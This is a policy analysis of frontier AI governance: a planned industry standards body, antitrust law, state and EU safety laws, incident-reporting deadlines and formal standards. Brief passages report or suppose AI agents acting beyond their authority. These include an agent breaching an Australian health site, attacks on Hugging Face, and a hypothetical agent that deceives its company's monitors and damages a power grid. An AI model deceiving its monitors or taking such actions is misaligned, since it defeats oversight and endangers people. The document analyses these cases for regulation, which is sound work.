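The Appia Foundation is working on a narrower problem by developing specifications for assessing AI systems. An assessment specification generally sets out what an assessor should examine and what evidence to record. If two companies' assessors followed the same specification, readers could compare their reports much more easily. Like UL's e-bike standard, though, the specification would not be binding on its own.

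### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that its funding should be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", so that it could afford good researchers and enough computing power. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026).

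Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are developing plans for an AI safety standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already talking before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

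The companies had originally wanted the government to take part. According to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account of the same reporting, by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the draft's failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

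SAFA would have four main jobs, according to 李. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. Spelling out how to carry out the promises would deal directly with the differences between the companies' frameworks.

The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt that the centre has the resources for increasingly complicated tests.

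Membership is also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the planners did not expect Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this would become a barrier to entry, and critics have already made the same objection to rules written by the leading companies.

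The choice of leaders matters for the same reason. People under discussion for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the technical problems well, but SAFA would certify organisations like METR and set rules for OpenAI, so it would need to manage their conflicts of interest. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list.

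Nobody appears to have announced SAFA's launch by early December 2026. Almost all the public details come from anonymous sources in September, and the plan may have changed since.

### When competitors may agree on safety

Competition law can complicate an industry body's efforts to set and enforce a common standard. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most technical standards under the more lenient "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

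Better safety does not by itself count as such a benefit. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

AI companies can therefore probably develop tests together and warn one another about attacks, provided they don't discuss prices or business plans. An agreement to stop training larger models until a certain date would be much riskier legally because it resembles a limit on output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. A common minimum standard falls between these cases, and its legality would depend on how much it restricted competition and whether a less restrictive rule would achieve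 the same purpose.

Companies can also be sued over how they write a standard. In 1980, an American fire safety association was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, in its model electrical code. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel side antitrust immunity. SAFA's members could face a similar case if they wrote a threshold mainly to keep open-weight models off the market.

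A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from damages if their procedures are open and balance the interests involved. It does not cover the companies that take part, so SAFA's founders would still be exposed to damages.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some whose benefits outweigh the restriction. The European Commission's guidelines normally treat a standard as harmless if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. A binding safety standard would not meet the last condition. It could still be lawful, but the companies that agreed to it might have to show that its benefits were real, that consumers shared them and that making it binding was necessary.

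In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to clean it better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on doing so. An AI standard that set a minimum and left each company free to be stricter would be easier to defend than one that also discouraged extra caution.

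Huijts, a competition lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion about Amodei's proposal to slow AI development. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible in the EU, as long as they do not stop other companies from entering the market or expanding.

### An exemption or clearer guidance

Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver from American antitrust law, which lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have resisted, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Supporters of a waiver worry less that companies will be convicted than that their lawyers will be too cautious. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of scrutiny may deter companies from joint testing and information sharing even when these would clearly help. An article in Lawfare, a publication on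 law and national security, suggests that Congress could copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have tried to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the end of November, so the exemption had not yet become law.

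Opponents of an antitrust exemption would rather use existing law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership. Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel discussion published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption. One said companies had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought existing law left room for a standards organisation.

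Many panel members wanted guidance, for instance through a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A letter is quicker to issue than a law is to pass, and easier to withdraw if the plan turns out badly. But a favourable letter does not stop a competitor from suing. It would probably give companies enough confidence to write shared tests and incident rules, though perhaps not to agree on a pause.

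### How SAFA compares with its predecessors

The Responsible Care column describes the programme in the years that King and Lenox studied. The association later began to require independent certification.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Poor grades seen by peers, higher premiums, pressure on boards | Expulsion, apparently never used | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not specified |
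| Outside supervision | A regulator that can shut plants | None of the programme itself | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None |
| Non-members | None, because every operator joined | Free to ignore the codes | Mostly barred from dealing with the public | Meta and many open-weight developers, at least at first |

SAFA's founders modelled it on FINRA, but their plan lacks government backing, which makes it more like Responsible Care. It improves on the early version of that programme, in which companies checked themselves, because certified outsiders would do the checking. This would make breaches easier to find, but solving the prisoners' dilemma between AI companies also requires a penalty that outweighs the advantage of being careless.

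The checks may be weaker than they sound. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who thinks only two of the four can really talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. INPO's teams, by comparison, get much of their information by watching and questioning the people who run the plant.

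A separate agreement with the White House may produce some auditing before SAFA does. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement covers Meta, which SAFA might not cover at first. But it is voluntary, and the companies will choose auditors before SAFA has set any qualifications for auditors.

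SAFA could create sanctions without a new law. It could publish its test results, which INPO does not do, and customers might avoid a company that failed. Insurers could charge such a company more, but AI developers would have to find or create an equivalent of the mutual insurer that covered every nuclear operator. Members could also sign contracts that made them pay for breaches. These sanctions would have little effect on a developer that refused to join and whose customers did not mind.

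Punishing outsiders would raise the antitrust problem again. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to two nonmember securities firms in Texas without telling the firms why. The SEC had no power to review the order. If SAFA's members agreed to deny cloud computing to a developer that rejected their standard, they could face a similar claim.

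Government supervision would make such penalties easier to defend, as it does for FINRA. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei would go further and let the government halt the development of a dangerous model. But the White House wants the companies to agree on standards first, and without White House support the companies can do little to make other developers comply.

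## Whether laws and formal standards are pulling the frameworks together

The White House has left AI companies to agree on standards first, but the EU and several American states already have laws on frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that they require much the same steps from developers but differ in which models and dangers they cover. It is harder to tell whether the laws are making the companies' own frameworks more alike, because legislators took many of the required steps from those frameworks.

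### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act covers the most models. Its safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives few details, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code and follow it, or show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

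Signatories give their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. California relies more on publication. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to put its whole framework on its website, apart from trade secrets and sensitive security details. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses the thresholds, but it must comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not.

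New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of a large developer and fines of up to $30 million. In March 2026 the state adopted California's definition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York also requires large developers to register, disclose their main owners and help pay for the programme. Its law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Illinois will also require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

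| Law | Who it covers | What developers must publish | Who checks | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Under the Code, a summary of the framework and model reports where this reduces risk | AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
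| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for large ones | Framework, and a report on each new model | Attorney General, with no compulsory outside evaluation | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | A new state office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
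| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers and their auditors | Similar to California | Independent auditors | Penalties that can also reach auditors | January 2027, audits 2028 |
| Australia's plan | "Frontier AI" companies operating there, not yet defined | Safety and security framework | A new regulator, and independent evaluators | "Significant", with no amount yet | Not set |

The penalties differ much more than the duties. For one violation by a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 million in California, about ten minutes' revenue, and $1.5 billion in the EU. A few weeks' lead over a rival is probably worth far more than $1 million to such a company, so California's law must depend much more on publicity than on fines.

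New York has done more than California to prepare for enforcement. Its new office, DIGIT, is part of the state's financial regulator. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California has no comparable reviewer, so a company there could publish a weak framework and follow it exactly without breaking any rule.

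Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six proposed duties, which include security controls, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and a published framework. It also notes that the announcement did not mention limits on how regulators could use information that a company volunteers about an incident. A parliamentary committee had recommended such limits, since a company may stay silent if its report could be used as evidence against it. The government has agreed to explore something similar.

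### The same steps for different dangers

CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ on who has duties, which models are covered, which risks matter and how much harm is catastrophic.

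The choice of computing threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, which put three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about 15 more between that and the lower European one. On those figures, the EU covers about six times as many models. The American count is almost certainly too low, because the three models came from xAI and OpenAI, yet New York expects Anthropic to register too. Outsiders have to guess how much computation went into most models, and the American laws also count the computation used for later training, such as fine-tuning.

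Even when the laws list the same danger, they can define it differently. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack in which a model helped a human hacker at every step might fall outside the definition. The EU Code covers models that make large attacks easier for people. SB 53 also requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

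None of these laws sets a capability threshold or names a test that every model must pass. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore comply with all of them and still keep their incompatible thresholds for biological weapons. Of the four degrees of agreement, the laws have produced some shared vocabulary and a common procedure, but no shared tests or common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

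CSIS attributes the similarities to "coevolution" between governments and companies, and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, then led one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and the report that guided SB 53. The same few companies lobbied in each place. The American computing threshold came from an order President Biden signed in 2023.

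Legislators also reached agreement by dropping the strictest duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the later state bills revived the idea. An early version of the RAISE Act barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, but the final version does not. California and New York both removed requirements for outside evaluation from their drafts, so Illinois is the only one of the three states to make outside checks compulsory. A bipartisan draft in Congress from June 2026 follows the same pattern as the state laws and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

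### One incident and its reports

Suppose a large American developer sells a model in Europe and in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that one of its agents, running on that model, has deceived the company's monitors and broken into a German electricity network. The agent has permanently wrecked some of the control systems, and a hospital is running short of emergency power. The deception shows that the model poses a much greater risk of catastrophe than the company had thought.

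| Deadline | Who receives the report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable police or public safety authority | State laws allow 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Wednesday 3 March | The EU's AI Office | The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | DIGIT, in New York | The RAISE Act allows 72 hours |
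| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 allows 15 days |
| Tuesday 16 March | The Illinois authorities | SB 315 normally allows 15 days |
| None | Two federal bodies, the testing centre CAISSI and the National Security Agency | Voluntary |

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that a company that has warned the police within 24 hours must still report to New York within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the report until it has investigated fully. In Europe, the company would have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

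This is less work than the table suggests because California and New York ask for the same four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company could write one report for New York and send California a copy 12 days before its deadline. The strictest deadline can therefore serve as a common standard for reporting without any agreement between the states.

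Law firms differ on whether the state laws amount to a common standard. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three state laws as a "de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the New York law "another unique state standard". Crowell & Moring's description better fits the frameworks and the contents of a report, while Wiley's better fits the deadlines and New York's registration system.

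The definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile. Under California's SB 53, an incident must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. It is doubtful that SB 53 would require a report of an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little damage. Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough, and the developer has five days to report it.

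California and New York can both accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is about as strict. This would be a form of mutual recognition, but it requires a suitable federal rule first. In the meantime, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that receive reports late or not at all learn of incidents sooner.

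### Voluntary measures in Washington and London

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures, including the early-access scheme in the June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord, a September agreement on auditors and internal controls. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep to the accord.

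The obvious body to pull the frameworks together would be the US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs it as acting director.

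CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. The lack of publications may matter most for harmonisation, because other evaluators cannot repeat or adopt tests they have never seen. Wiblin suggests that Congress could put proper funding for CAISSI into a bill that is hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

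CAISSI has produced one potentially useful common document, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, which it published with two federal security agencies on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

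An event can meet these definitions without anyone being hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want companies to share details of incidents and near-misses with the government, and with the public as early as feasible. If the states adopted the same definitions, they would learn about many more failures before anyone was injured. The practices are voluntary, so they are probably not strict enough for California to accept in place of its own reporting rules.

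UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tries to turn its research into best practices, standards and protocols, and to build agreement on them among developers and other governments. On 12 October, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the challenges facing frontier developers. The same day, Britain's AI minister announced plans to amend a cybersecurity bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that many details remain unsettled.

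The institute's influence depends on access to models, which companies grant voluntarily. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister acknowledged that such access is not certain to last when a country depends on someone else's technology. Developers might adopt a British best practice on its merits, but the institute cannot require them to follow it or to allow checks on whether they do.

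### Why Europe's standards came late

A European harmonised standard has more legal force than this kind of advice. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A regulator can still challenge the company, but has to show why following the standard was not enough. A company that uses another method has to justify it.

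The presumption can also save a company an outside inspection. Under the AI Act, a company that makes certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may assess its own product if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise it must have the product assessed by a notified body, one of the private certifiers that also approve medical devices.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The request came a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the drafters had to start from a text that was still changing. They also could not simply copy international standards, because many of those help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In October 2025, the two bodies agreed to shorten their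 procedure, partly by letting some drafts skip the final vote.

The Act's duties for most high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply, so the EU amended the Act. Since July 2026, the deadline for these systems has been 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

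The delay did not apply to the duties on frontier models. Developers can use the Code of Practice to meet those duties until a harmonised standard exists. The Code took less than ten months to write. Its drafters consulted about 1,000 people and organisations but did not need a vote by national standards institutes. However, following the Code does not bring the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. Europe got usable rules for frontier AI sooner by accepting a weaker document, which supports the argument for agreeing on basic duties first and leaving detailed standards for later.

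### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known formal standard that an AI company can be certified to. It covers the company's management system for AI. Auditors look for a policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

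ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the quality management standard ISO 9001 than to a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. A certificate does not mean that any particular model is safe. The standard has no capability thresholds and no test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, so two certified companies could still disagree about when a model is too dangerous to release. Each company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

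American law gives companies only a mild reason to use such standards. Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* cites as examples ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, but the statute names neither. A developer could arguably comply by explaining why it used very little of either. But if CAISSI or the planned industry authority produced good tests, the same clause would require large developers to say publicly how they had taken them into account.

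There are many AI standards to choose from. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a British database. ISO and IEC (counted together), the engineers' association IEEE, and the International Telecommunication Union had each issued more than 50. The number of distinct standards is lower because the database lists some versions of the same standard separately. The entries cover subjects from speech recognition to corporate governance, and only some concern safety.

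The total number of standards is a poor measure of fragmentation by itself. Schiff cites an earlier study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, and laptops work because most of those standards cover different parts or functions. Problems arise when several documents cover the same subject and a company cannot tell which one its regulator or customers will accept. Schiff thinks some variety is useful for different sectors, but attributes part of the overlap to poor coordination and to organisations competing to lead.

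He also distinguishes standards that prescribe a process from those that prescribe an outcome. An auditor can easily confirm that a company carried out a risk assessment, but the company may have treated it as a formality. An outcome standard, such as a maximum error rate, leaves the company free to choose its methods but may be hard to audit or easy to game. This helps explain CSIS's findings. Governments can require every developer to assess its risks without agreeing on how to measure them, but they need that agreement to set a common limit on risk.

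### Whether companies have responded to the law

The laws did not create the frameworks. METR's count of companies with a published policy was the same in December 2025 as in March, although the EU had published its Code and California had passed SB 53 in between. According to SB 53, the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. The law's main effect on those companies may be to stop them from abandoning their frameworks, since a large developer that took its framework offline today would risk a fine in California.

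Some evidence suggests that the laws have changed what the frameworks cover. As American and European deadlines approached, Meta added provisions on loss of control, which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. The timing is consistent with Meta responding to the laws, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also been paying more attention to misalignment, so Meta may have been following its competitors.

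A better test is whether companies now cover dangers they would leave out if no law listed them. Anthropic is a useful case because it rewrote its policy several times after SB 53 took effect.

| Danger | SB 53 | EU Code | Thresholds in Anthropic's policy, Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Only without human oversight | Yes | No |
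| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |

The law does not seem to have pulled Anthropic's main policy towards a common list, since the last column still differs from the other two. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California, which covers cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapon, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A comparison of the companies' voluntary policies may therefore understate how much their legal commitments overlap.

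The EU Code seems to have had a similarly limited effect on manipulation. Anthropic and Google both signed it, so both have to assess this risk. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, but Anthropic still had none in its voluntary policy a year after. Mistral also signed, and the Future of Life Institute gave its framework an F, but Mistral may have given the AI Office more than it has shown the public, which the Code allows. European law could therefore be making companies' confidential documents more alike without outsiders being able to tell.

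SB 53 might encourage companies to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required. OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability, but said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

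A company's lawyers could conclude from this dispute that vague promises are safer than precise ones. In the same month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, though it gave competition as the reason and there is no evidence that it was trying to avoid fines. California requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, which makes it harder to weaken the framework quietly. But a careful company with a demanding framework still has more ways to break the law than a careless company with an undemanding one. A legal minimum would reduce this problem, because no company could lower it by rewriting its own policy.
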